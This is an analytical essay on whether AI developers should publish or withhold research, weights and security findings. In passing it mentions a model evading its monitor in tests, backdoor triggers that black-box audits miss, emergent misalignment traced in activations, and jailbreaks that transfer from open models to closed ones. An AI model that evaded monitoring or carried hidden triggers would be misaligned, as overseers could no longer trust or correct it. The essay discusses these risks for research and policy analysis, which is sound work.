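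Bostrom thought nearly all openness was good in the short term, because people can copy software and ideas almost for free, so sharing them lets more people benefit. Over a somewhat longer period, a company that has to give away every idea may spend less on finding new ones, so a law that forced openness might slow progress. But a single laboratory that chose to be more open would probably speed it up. Bostrom expected faster progress to do more good than harm in this period, for example by improving healthcare and reducing road deaths.

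He considered two problems that the arrival of superintelligence would pose. The control problem is how to make an AI system do what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to ensure that the people who command it use it for the common good. His main worry about openness was that it would make the race between developers closer, because a leader that publishes its algorithms and code loses much of its advantage.

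In a close race, a developer that pauses for safety work risks losing its lead. Bostrom imagines a safety mechanism that takes another six months to finish after the rest of the system works. A company with a nine-month lead can finish it and still be first, but if openness has cut that lead to three months, the company will fall behind a less careful rival. The same is true of safety measures that hurt performance, such as one that makes the system run a hundred times slower.

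A close race also has more competitors in it. Suppose each developer near the front has a 10% chance of being willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards, and that these chances are independent. With three developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 27%.

With fifteen companies, the probability is 1 − 0.9^15 ≈ 79%. The numbers are invented, but they show how openness could raise the risk even without making any individual company more reckless.

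Bostrom doubted that many competing AI systems would keep each other in check, partly because developers who share code are likely to build similar systems with the same flaws. He accepted that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI. But openness also increases the number of parties who have to agree before anyone can control a dangerous technology. He judged the political effects of a closer race to be negative overall from the standpoint of someone whose priority is to avoid existential catastrophe. A reader who fears dictatorship more than failed coordination could reasonably disagree.

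Bostrom did not conclude that developers should be secretive about everything. He considered several kinds of openness separately.

| Open about | Main benefit | Main danger | Bostrom's view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science and source code | Benefits spread faster, with less risk of monopoly | A closer race, with no time to pause | Less costly early than late |
| Safety methods and risks | More people can work on control | Sensitive details may spill over | Good, if little spills over |
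| Capabilities and forecasts | Society can prepare | Rivals may speed up | Mixed |
| Goals and governance | Rivals have more reason to trust each other | Few | Generally good |

Bostrom argues that openness about science and code does less harm early in AI development, because the information would spread anyway before anyone built a dangerous system. A developer could therefore publish its work at first and stop later. But if it is free to stop, its promise to share isn't credible, as OpenAI's supporters found when it retreated from its founding promises. The early period is probably over now that leading companies are months apart and their models help to build their successors. Bostrom's argument is therefore a stronger reason to withhold training methods in 2026 than it was in 2017, but it still favours publishing safety research and plans.

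### How much companies publish

The most detailed measure of what companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other products can build on. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 about the resources used to build the company's flagship model, 30 about the model itself and its release, and 36 about its use. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores, and this raised the scores by almost 10 points on average.

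The average final score was 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while Elon Musk's xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Their scores in particular areas are more informative than the totals.

| Area | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | IBM | Average of 13 companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sources of training data | 25% | 33% | 8% | 100% | 31% |
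| Computing power | 0% | 11% | 0% | 100% | 26% |
| Risks | 60% | 20% | 60% | 100% | 32% |
| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 40% | 80% | 80% | 37% |
| Monitoring after release | 57% | 43% | 71% | 100% | 43% |

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed far more about risks and safeguards than about how they built their models, roughly the pattern recommended in Bostrom's analysis. They also had self-interested reasons for this. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that companies may see their computing power as a competitive advantage.

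IBM's score shows that a company can disclose almost everything, and Wan and colleagues infer that transparency is largely a matter of choice. But IBM said that one of its Granite models cost only about $10 million. The secrets of a company with a frontier model are worth much more, so IBM's example is weak evidence of how much Anthropic or OpenAI would lose by being equally open.

The index also shows that outsiders can check little of the evidence companies publish. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Four companies tested for risks before release and reported the results at release, but outsiders could reproduce only IBM's tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Such overlap can raise a model's score and make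 it appear more capable than it is.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024, but this exaggerates the decline in transparency because the researchers made the index stricter and kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged. They also had to compile Anthropic's disclosures themselves, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher. The companies' behavior is better evidence that they became less open. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. Meta published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), although anyone could download the model's weights.

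An index of this kind can't count research papers that a company never publishes. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former employees, that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Papers about generative AI that the company considered "strategic" had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) could not imagine the company publishing its transformer papers now. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT and almost every other large language model. That gave Google's future competitors one of the most valuable ideas in the field,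 so the company's caution is easy to understand.

Researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. This is harder to excuse than delaying a training method for six months, which gives up some scientific progress to protect a lead, because it misleads readers of the remaining papers, who see only the successes. The sources were anonymous, and DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

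A newer measure suggests that the leading companies are now well ahead of the others. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. According to the institute's summary, Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing, a category with ten indicators, while two companies got a B− and the other six got a D+ or worse. The panel credited Anthropic with publishing its model specifications and system prompts, the standing instructions given to its models. These grades depend more on judgement than the transparency scores do, and the institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The grades also predate the loss curves and measurements of AI's share of research that OpenAI and Anthropic published later in the year.

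### Publishing what a private model finds

Companies increasingly publish an unreleased model's results while keeping the model private, as Anthropic did with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This works very well for mathematics. Every step of a formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks that it follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Anyone can run the program without access to the model.

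A person still has to read the theorem and its definitions, because the program can't check whether they express the question mathematicians care about. Lean's main library, for instance, defines 1 divided by 0 as 0 for convenience, so a carelessly written theorem could be true only because of that convention. But reading the statement is far easier than checking a long proof by hand, and it doesn't require the model either.

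A proof also gives outsiders solid evidence that the model is useful enough to help prove a famous theorem. But it doesn't show how much the mathematicians helped, how many attempts the model needed, or how many other problems it failed to solve. Solving ten problems out of ten would be much more impressive than solving ten out of 10,000. Outsiders therefore have to trust the company's account of how capable the private model is.

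Safety experiments on a private model are hard for outsiders to check. Suppose a company reports that an internal model tried to evade its monitor in 2 of 1,000 test runs. A statistician can work out that the true rate for those tests is probably between 0.02% and 0.7%, but nobody outside the company can find out whether more realistic tests would have produced a rate of 20%. Outsiders can run the same tests on a public model, but if they get a different result, they won't know whether the company made a mistake or the two models differ. Rival companies with similar models are best placed to repeat the experiment, which is a good reason to publish the test even when the model stays private.

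Many discoveries fall between these two cases. A software maintainer can confirm a flaw by reproducing it, without using the model that found it. A laboratory can test a drug that a private model designed, but the testing takes considerable time and money.

Releasing a model doesn't guarantee that outsiders will check it promptly. *Frontier Lag*, a 2026 audit of academic papers that test AI, compared the best model in each of 12,526 papers with the frontier when the paper came out. It puts the average gap at 7.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in April 2023 and 22.5 points in April 2026. Many of the papers are about medicine, so the figures may not describe work by AI safety specialists. But they suggest that academic journals are now too slow to be the main check on frontier models, and that outsiders depend heavily on what companies publish.

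### When safety research makes models more capable

The strongest objection to sharing safety research is that some of it also helps developers build more powerful systems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the classic example. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system without writing down its goal. A person compares pairs of short clips of the system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict which clip the person will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the system. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 of these comparisons. They developed the method largely for safety, since people often can't write down exactly what they want.

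The method proved commercially valuable. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter language model trained with human feedback to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI then used the method to train ChatGPT, which greatly intensified competition between AI companies.

Christiano has since defended the work, arguing that companies would soon have found something similar and that researchers had to solve the simpler problems before they could study harder ones. The first argument is persuasive because every company wanted models that followed instructions. When a discovery is nearly inevitable, publishing it makes more powerful models arrive sooner only by the time rivals would have taken to find it. The argument is weaker for an unexpected discovery that only one company was likely to make.

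Publishing a safety method lets every developer use it, but may also bring superintelligence forward and leave less time to prepare. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose wider use of the method lowers the chance of a disaster by 1 percentage point, and an extra year of preparation would lower it by 3 points. If publication brings superintelligence forward by one month, the lost time raises the risk by about 0.25 points, so the developer should publish. If it brings superintelligence forward by six months, the lost time raises the risk by 1.5 points, and publication does more harm than good.

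Most safety findings are probably closer to the first case. A description of how a model deceived its monitors wouldn't help a rival much in training a better model, and neither would a template for a safety case. Deciding whether to publish a way to find faulty reinforcement learning environments would be harder. Kaplan blames such environments for some recent misalignment, so sharing the technique could make rivals' models safer. It would probably also make them more capable, because their developers would waste less computing power on bad training.

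## Which findings should be delayed or kept secret?

Most safety research helps people avoid accidents, but some findings would help a thief, a spy or a careless competitor just as much. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) proposed judging such findings by whether publication would help attackers more than it would help the people trying to stop them.

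Their test deals mainly with deliberate misuse. It leaves out the ordinary benefits of science and races between developers, so a finding can fail the test and still be worth publishing.

### What attackers and defenders gain

Publishing a finding does little harm if attackers would discover it themselves or hear about it from other attackers anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers, because a finding that a foreign intelligence service already knows may still be worth keeping from thousands of ordinary criminals.

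Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers decide whether to publish by asking what they would want the whole field to do, even if another group is about to publish the same result. If five laboratories each publish because they expect the other four to, they may release something that all five would have preferred to keep private. The advice is good for laboratories that could agree on a policy, but it is less helpful when the other group is a foreign company that will publish regardless of what others do.

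Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. A paper may contain everything they need, or it may be useless without expensive equipment and years of training. Even purely defensive research can help them, since a description of a detector can show them how to avoid it.

Publication therefore most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Its limits depend on what researchers publish. A new idea mostly helps strong research groups that had not thought of it, code helps weaker programmers, and trained weights help people who can't afford to train a model. Researchers can narrow this zone by publishing the idea without the code, but other people often write the code soon afterwards.

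Similar questions apply to defenders, who may already know about the problem or be unable to use the information. It also matters how many more people will start working on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how much it costs to put in place everywhere. The owner of a website can repair it for every visitor at once, but some flaws have to be fixed one place at a time. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace each building's lock system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing such flaws was normal.

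Publishing some knowledge does almost nothing to help people defend against its misuse. Publishing uranium enrichment methods in the 1960s, for example, would have helped more countries build nuclear bombs without helping anyone build a better shelter.

### Coordinated disclosure and its limits

In computer security, people who find a flaw usually warn the software maker before publishing it, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The finder and the maker agree on a deadline, often around 90 days, which puts pressure on some makers who would otherwise ignore the report. Once the flaw is published, users can see why they need to update.

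Shevlane and Dafoe think this works well for software because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers would also have found many of the flaws anyway. During the argument over GPT-2, AI researchers borrowed these norms without checking that the same conditions held. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students who copied the model, told Shevlane and Dafoe that software delays often last only about a month, and criticised OpenAI for waiting much longer. But software delays give somebody time to write a patch, and EFF had pointed out that there was no patch to wait for with GPT-2.

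Much AI misuse exploits ordinary social habits, which are harder to change than code. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, which worked because people recognise one another by voice. People would lose a lot by giving up that habit.

Detecting fakes is an imperfect substitute for a patch. Grover is a model built to write fake news so that researchers could study it. When its developers filtered out the articles their own detector recognised, the remaining articles were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many of them. A detector for faked voices might work in a laboratory but be unacceptable in practice if it had to listen to everyone's phone calls.

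Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant share of cases, and more often than in computer security. They wrote before AI systems could find large numbers of serious software flaws. Many of the findings that AI companies now have to handle are the kind that coordinated disclosure was designed for. But the practice depends on maintainers keeping up with the reports, and by November 2026 they had patched only about an eighth of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

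### Three findings compared

The table applies these factors to a flaw in one program, a weakness in a widely used cipher (a way of scrambling information so that only the intended reader can unscramble it), and a training method that makes models more capable. The entries are rough judgements about typical cases.

| Question | Flaw in one program | Weakness in a widely used cipher | Better training method |
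| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would others find it anyway? | Often, and sooner now that AI can search for flaws | Probably, once several developers have strong enough models | Usually, but perhaps much later |
| Who gains most from full publication? | Criminals with little skill, if it includes attack code | Well-funded groups that lack the mathematics | Companies with many chips but fewer ideas |
| Does a fix exist? | Usually | Yes, if there is a sound replacement | No |
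| How fast can the fix spread? | Days for a browser, years for some machines | Years | There is nothing to spread |
| Who should hear about it first? | The program's maintainers | Standards bodies and makers of major software | Nobody can repair it |

Coordinated disclosure suits the program. A 90-day deadline would be far too short for the cipher, because banks, phones and government networks may depend on it, and replacing it everywhere takes years.

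The training method has the weakest case for publication. A company can't wait for a patch before publishing it, and the people best placed to use it are rival developers. Publication may do harm by speeding up the race towards systems that nobody can control. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left this harm out of their test, so the test probably understates the danger. Once rivals have found the method themselves, secrecy mainly keeps universities and independent researchers from understanding how the strongest models work.

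### When word leaks before the fix

Coordinated disclosure depends on everybody keeping a flaw secret until the fix is ready. In October 2026 that failed for PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers had audited PHP with OpenAI and Google models and reported two critical flaws. The Next Web covered the emergency fixes that PHP's developers released on 21 October, but news of the flaws had got out before the release.

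A leak like this is bad for defenders even if it contains few details. Anyone with a capable AI model now knows that searching PHP's code is likely to turn up the flaw, while website owners have no fix to install. The safest thing owners can do is take their sites offline or restrict who can reach them, which causes some of the same disruption as an attack. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access.

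Releasing the fix doesn't end the danger, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to see what changed. SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but that there was no sign of mass exploitation. That is a fairly good outcome for a failed disclosure, though it doesn't prove that the fear was exaggerated, because the restrictions and rushed updates may have prevented attacks.

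The leak also shows why a finder shouldn't tell everyone who might benefit from an early warning. Telling more people lets more of them prepare, but it also makes a leak more likely. If 50 people know a secret and each has a 1% chance of revealing it before the fix is ready, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. With 10 people, it is under 10%.

### The cryptography that Anthropic published

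AI companies faced a harder version of this problem when their models became good at cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers and similar systems. At first they could publish their findings without much danger. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and another on a simplified version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

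According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and coordinated the announcement with them. The designers withdrew HAWK 17 hours after publication. HAWK had been open to public attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review, so the finding may have saved people from adopting a weak system.

The timing also helped. Software makers are moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers, and standards bodies are still choosing some of the systems. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green as saying there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis". Changing a standard is much easier before billions of devices use it.

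On 30 November, Anthropic published a larger set of results about lattice cryptography, which underlies several of the new standards. One was a new attack that would need a quantum computer, and others gave stronger reasons to trust some kinds of lattice system. Anthropic had shared the results with several outside experts on 16 November, so the experts' assessment came out on the same day as the papers.

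The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that, against the current US standards, the new attack would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. The panel expected researchers to improve the attack soon but could not say whether the improvements would ever threaten real systems. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, combining systems that rest on different mathematics, and making each one easy to replace.

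The panel also asked AI companies to report which systems their models had failed to break and how much effort went into the attempts. Companies rarely publish failures, but these reports would be especially useful. If a model uses a great deal of computing power to attack a cipher and fails, people have more reason to trust the cipher, and attackers learn little they can use.

### The discoveries that the companies kept back

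Two days later, US officials revealed that AI companies had privately reported other discoveries, this time affecting cryptography already in use, but did not name the affected systems. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quoted a joint statement by the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other bodies saying that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects US government secrets, told the owners of classified and military networks to switch to post-quantum systems faster. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the call (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

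Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave a few more details in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the new post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had promptly told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

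Shevlane and Dafoe's factors help explain why, within a week, Anthropic published one set of findings and withheld the other. Nobody can use the lattice attack today, and experts need the details to decide whether the new standards need changing. The withheld weaknesses affect systems that people already rely on, and most defenders, such as a bank's computer department, can move to the new standards without knowing how an attack on the old ones works. Publishing the method would therefore help attackers much more than defenders.

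The secret may not last long, though. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that others can as well. Suppose that in each quarter there is a 20% chance that some hostile group makes the same discovery. The chance that it has done so after *n* quarters is

1 − 0.8^*n*.

That is 36% after half a year, 83% after two years and 97% after four. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, so secrecy could protect them for much of the move. An organisation that needs four years will probably still be using the old cryptography when attackers learn how to break it. On these invented numbers, slow organisations gain more from an early public warning than from secrecy.

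The warning also had drawbacks. Like the PHP leak, it revealed to anyone capable of searching that a search would probably succeed. It also confused people. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complained that many were mixing up the published lattice work with the undisclosed discoveries. NIST, the US agency responsible for civilian cryptography standards, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but it named no affected systems and did not seem to address the undisclosed discoveries. Bitcoin lost more than 20% of its value, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026).

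Soghoian, an independent security expert, feared that panicked organisations would rush to replace their cryptography and break important systems. He wanted the government to brief outside cryptographers and let them speak. Naming the affected systems would help administrators decide what to replace first, but also show attackers where to look. The officials could reasonably withhold the names for a few weeks while the most important services switch. If the secrecy lasts for years, administrators will need the names more, and rivals will probably have worked them out.

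### A pause in the research itself

The government apparently went further than asking the companies to keep the findings secret. Axios reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials they were making much faster progress than expected. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared China might steal it.

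Accounts of the pause differ. Two people told Reuters that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* in The Jerusalem Post. One said Anthropic's pause had been in place since October. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied, and Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their joint statement. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 8 December that the agency disputed the claim that it had asked for one.

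Reuters's sources also said the NSA was considering rules that would require researchers in AI companies to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, give the agency a first look at significant findings, and make companies limit what their customers could do. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements. OpenAI's Altman said it was up to the government to decide who sees such work and when.

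Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, made the best-known case against slowing discovery. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure of anything that threatens systems in use, but distinguishes caution about publishing from slowing discovery itself. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her reasons don't depend on it.

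A pause has one advantage over secrecy, because nobody can steal an attack that nobody has worked out. This matters a lot if the companies can't protect their files from foreign spies. But the officials can't pause research in China, and Wheatley reports that some experts think China's best models are only about 90 days behind American ones. A long American pause could leave defenders knowing less than attackers.

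The answer may differ for old and new cryptography. Everyone already has reason to replace the old systems, so developing better attacks on them adds little for defenders and creates something worth stealing. With the new systems, it would be much better to find a weakness now than after everyone has switched to them. If the government wants a pause, it should at least let the companies keep testing the new systems. Some techniques may work against both, so it won't always be clear which research a pause should cover.

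Wheatley reported experts' fears that the proposed clearances would force foreign employees to abandon their research, including work they had written themselves. Giving the NSA a first look at findings is also a problem, because the agency might want to use a weakness before anyone repairs it. Soghoian told Reuters that people never know whether the agency's offensive or defensive side is in charge.

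### Publishing nothing by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, tried much broader secrecy. In November 2018 Soares, then its executive director, announced that most of MIRI's new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone specifically decided to release them, usually because publication would help safety. MIRI continued to publish some theoretical work.

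MIRI was trying to understand intelligent systems well enough to make them safe. Soares worried that this understanding could also help others build more powerful systems, and that researchers often couldn't tell in advance which ideas were dangerous. If MIRI held back a finding, it could still publish it later.

He also gave a more practical reason. MIRI's researchers were holding back from some lines of thought because they would have to consider whether each idea was safe to share. They said they thought more freely in closed sessions. Privacy also saved them time explaining half-finished ideas to strangers.

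When the institute keeps findings secret, outside experts can't correct mistakes in them, and a young researcher who publishes nothing has little to show the next employer. Donors and potential recruits have to judge the institute by its reputation. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell a promising project from a failing one, and people in a small group that agrees about most things may be slow to notice the difference.

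In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research it had begun in 2017 was going more slowly than hoped and that it was looking for another approach. By January 2024 it ranked policy work first, public communication second and research third, because it doubted that alignment research would succeed in time. Soares, who had earlier explained why MIRI would say less, later wrote a book for the general public.

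This doesn't prove that secrecy caused the failure, since the problem was extremely hard and more open groups didn't solve it either. Most of the private results were never released, so outsiders can't tell whether the policy kept dangerous ideas away from AI companies or merely hid ideas that didn't work. That uncertainty is a serious drawback of the policy. When a group delays a finding and publishes it later, people can at least judge whether the delay was worthwhile.

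### Narrower ways to hold back

Delay is most useful when someone has work to do before publication, such as writing a patch. Google DeepMind's reported six-month wait for "strategic" papers isn't tied to any such task. The wait protects the company's lead and might give it more time for safety work, but readers can't tell whether the company uses it for that. A developer that delays a safety finding could avoid this doubt by announcing what it is waiting for and the date it will reconsider.

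A developer can immediately publish part of a finding, describing the danger and what people should do about it but leaving out the method. This works for the cryptography discoveries because people can apply the remedy without knowing the method. It is a poor fit for a new training method, since rivals who read that it produced a large improvement would learn what to look for, and everyone else would have nothing to fix.

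Private sharing helps defenders only if the recipients want to fix the problem and have time to. PHP's developers had both the will and the time, but many open-source maintainers want to fix problems and can't keep up, and an intelligence agency may have mixed motives. When the recipient might fail to act on a finding, the developer should also tell someone with a different interest, such as a standards body or a few independent experts, and agree on a deadline.

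MIRI's default of secrecy makes more sense for some kinds of research than for a whole institution. By default, an AI company could keep new training methods private and publish safety tests and incident reports, with exceptions when someone makes a good case. Researchers would then know the rule before they start, which addresses Soares's worry about having to judge every idea as it comes up.

Companies could also make their secret findings easier to check later. A developer can publish only a digital fingerprint of a report, called a hash. If it later releases the report, anyone can confirm that the text hasn't changed since the hash was published. The researchers get credit for the date of their discovery, and outsiders can compare what the company knew with what it said at the time. But this only works if the company eventually releases the report, and publishing a hash doesn't force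 it to.

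## Do outside researchers need the weights?

Outsiders can use a hash to confirm that a company hasn't altered a secret report, but they usually need access to the model to find out whether the report was right. Access can range from an ordinary account to a full copy of the weights. Developers are much more nervous about giving out copies because they can't take them back.

### What each level of access allows

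With black-box access, a researcher sends the model inputs and sees its outputs. AISI needed little more than this to measure how far Mythos Preview could get through a simulated company network. Black-box testing is a good way to show that a model can do something, but a poor way to show that it won't do it.

If a researcher asks 3,000 questions and gets no dangerous answers, the usual statistical rule puts the failure rate below about 0.1% (3 in 3,000) with 95% confidence. A model that answers 100 million such questions a day could still fail 100,000 times a day. The rule also covers only questions like the ones in the test. A model may have a backdoor, a hidden trigger such as an odd phrase that makes it misbehave, and a researcher who can only ask questions would have to guess the trigger. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) lists backdoors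 among the failures that this kind of testing often misses.

Black-box access doesn't let a researcher study a model separately from its filters. When Claude Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, a weaker model answers it, so an outsider who tests Fable 5 on hacking may mostly be testing the classifiers.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit. Black-box testing shows how a system behaves in practice, works for any kind of model, and carries less risk of leaks than deeper access. These are good reasons to give every auditor at least black-box access, but they don't show that it is enough.

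Some developers also reveal the probability that a model assigned to each token. If a company did this for the pretrained version of a model, outsiders could calculate its loss on text they chose and check figures like those OpenAI and Anthropic published. They still couldn't tell what was happening inside the model.

Fine-tuning lets researchers look for abilities that a model has but has learned not to show. Betley and colleagues also used it to discover emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, although OpenAI kept the weights. Without the weights, they could not find where in the model the misalignment was.

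To find that out, researchers need the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it works on a prompt. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) used them in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* to study Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, after fine-tuning had made it misaligned. They averaged its activations over misaligned answers and over ordinary ones, then subtracted one average from the other. When they removed the resulting pattern from the model's activations as it ran, most of the misbehaviour disappeared. Removing the same pattern also reduced misbehaviour in versions trained on different bad data, which suggests that those versions had gone wrong in a similar way.

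Activations can also give some evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues use the example of an auditor who fears that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. An auditor who can only ask questions can only collect examples, but one with access to activations can train a small classifier to guess from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier can't tell, the chatbot probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This isn't proof, because the classifier might be too crude to find the information.

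Access to a model's internals also speeds up the search for failures. If each word in a 20-word prompt can be replaced with any of 50,000 others, there are about a million ways to change a single word. A tester who can only query the model has to try them. A tester with the weights can calculate which changes are most likely to produce a bad answer and try only those.

Researchers can do all of this without having their own copy of the weights. A developer can let outsiders run any procedure on its own computers while preventing them from copying the model. Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access. It allows all ten of the techniques they list for testing a model directly, compared with four for black-box access.

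Researchers with a copy of the weights depend less on the company. They can repeat an experiment after the company has retired the model, or run one that the company would have refused. But the weights don't show how the model was made. A researcher who wants to know what a model would be like without certain training data has to train another one, and checking whether the test questions were in the training data requires the data. Casper and colleagues call access to data, code, documentation and internal test results "outside-the-box" access, and for some questions it is more useful than the weights.

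Outside researchers rarely need their own copy of the weights for technical reasons. The better argument for giving them one is that whoever controls access to a model can revoke that access or offer it only to people they like.

### The case for publishing weights anyway

Open weights let people do research without asking anyone's permission. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, give the example of researchers who wanted to simulate how people behave, including how they insult each other. They needed a model without safety filters because most closed models would have suppressed the insults. Companies also regularly retire closed models, and then nobody can repeat the experiments done on them.

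Open weights also let users decide what a model may do, a decision the developer of a closed model makes for everyone. A hospital can adapt an open model and use it without sending patient records to another company. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes models that a large company would be unlikely to build. One New Zealand broadcaster makes speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language, although hardly anyone would pay for them. Farmers in East Africa can diagnose a diseased cassava leaf with a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

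These benefits get weaker near the frontier. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up about 1.5 terabytes, so holding the model in memory takes a cluster of expensive chips. Few people can run it themselves, although anyone may download it. Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to increase competition among companies that build products on them, but not among the few that supply chips.

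Open-weight releases also tend to leave out information about training data. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included as much of this information as the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

### The case against

The main objections to releasing a model's weights are that people can remove its safeguards, the developer can't see how they use it, and the developer can't take it back. Kapoor and colleagues accept all three. They add that companies which host open models for others could monitor some use, but this won't catch anyone who runs a model on their own machines.

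Releasing a model's weights can't be undone, which is more serious because the model's abilities can grow after release. Someone may later find a better way to fine-tune it or connect it to tools that didn't exist at the time.

Open weights can also weaken the safeguards of closed models. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as attacks on an open model. This method helped the researchers who reported the attacks, but criminals could use it too.

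The case for publishing weights is much stronger for models some way behind the frontier than for frontier models, because less capable models carry less risk of misuse and are still nearly as useful to science. Soligo and colleagues, for example, learned something important from a model with 14 billion parameters.

### Marginal risk, step by step

Whether an open model adds to a danger depends on what criminals could do without it. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for working this out. In 2024 they applied the steps to AI that finds flaws in software and concluded that open models added little risk. The evidence has changed enough since then to justify another review.

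1. **Identify the threat.** An analyst says who might do what, and with what resources. Here, a moderately skilled criminal downloads a model and uses it to attack a software flaw before users have installed the fix.

2. **Establish the existing risk.** Criminals attacked software long before open models existed, and free tools already automated part of the search for flaws. Skilled attackers could also study a published fix to work out what it repaired.

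3. **Establish the existing defences.** Companies use several layers of protection, so that one flaw doesn't expose everything, and many pay people who report flaws. Browsers update themselves.

4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find flaws. In October 2026, a report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. This was a researchers' test, so it shows what criminals could do and not what they have done.

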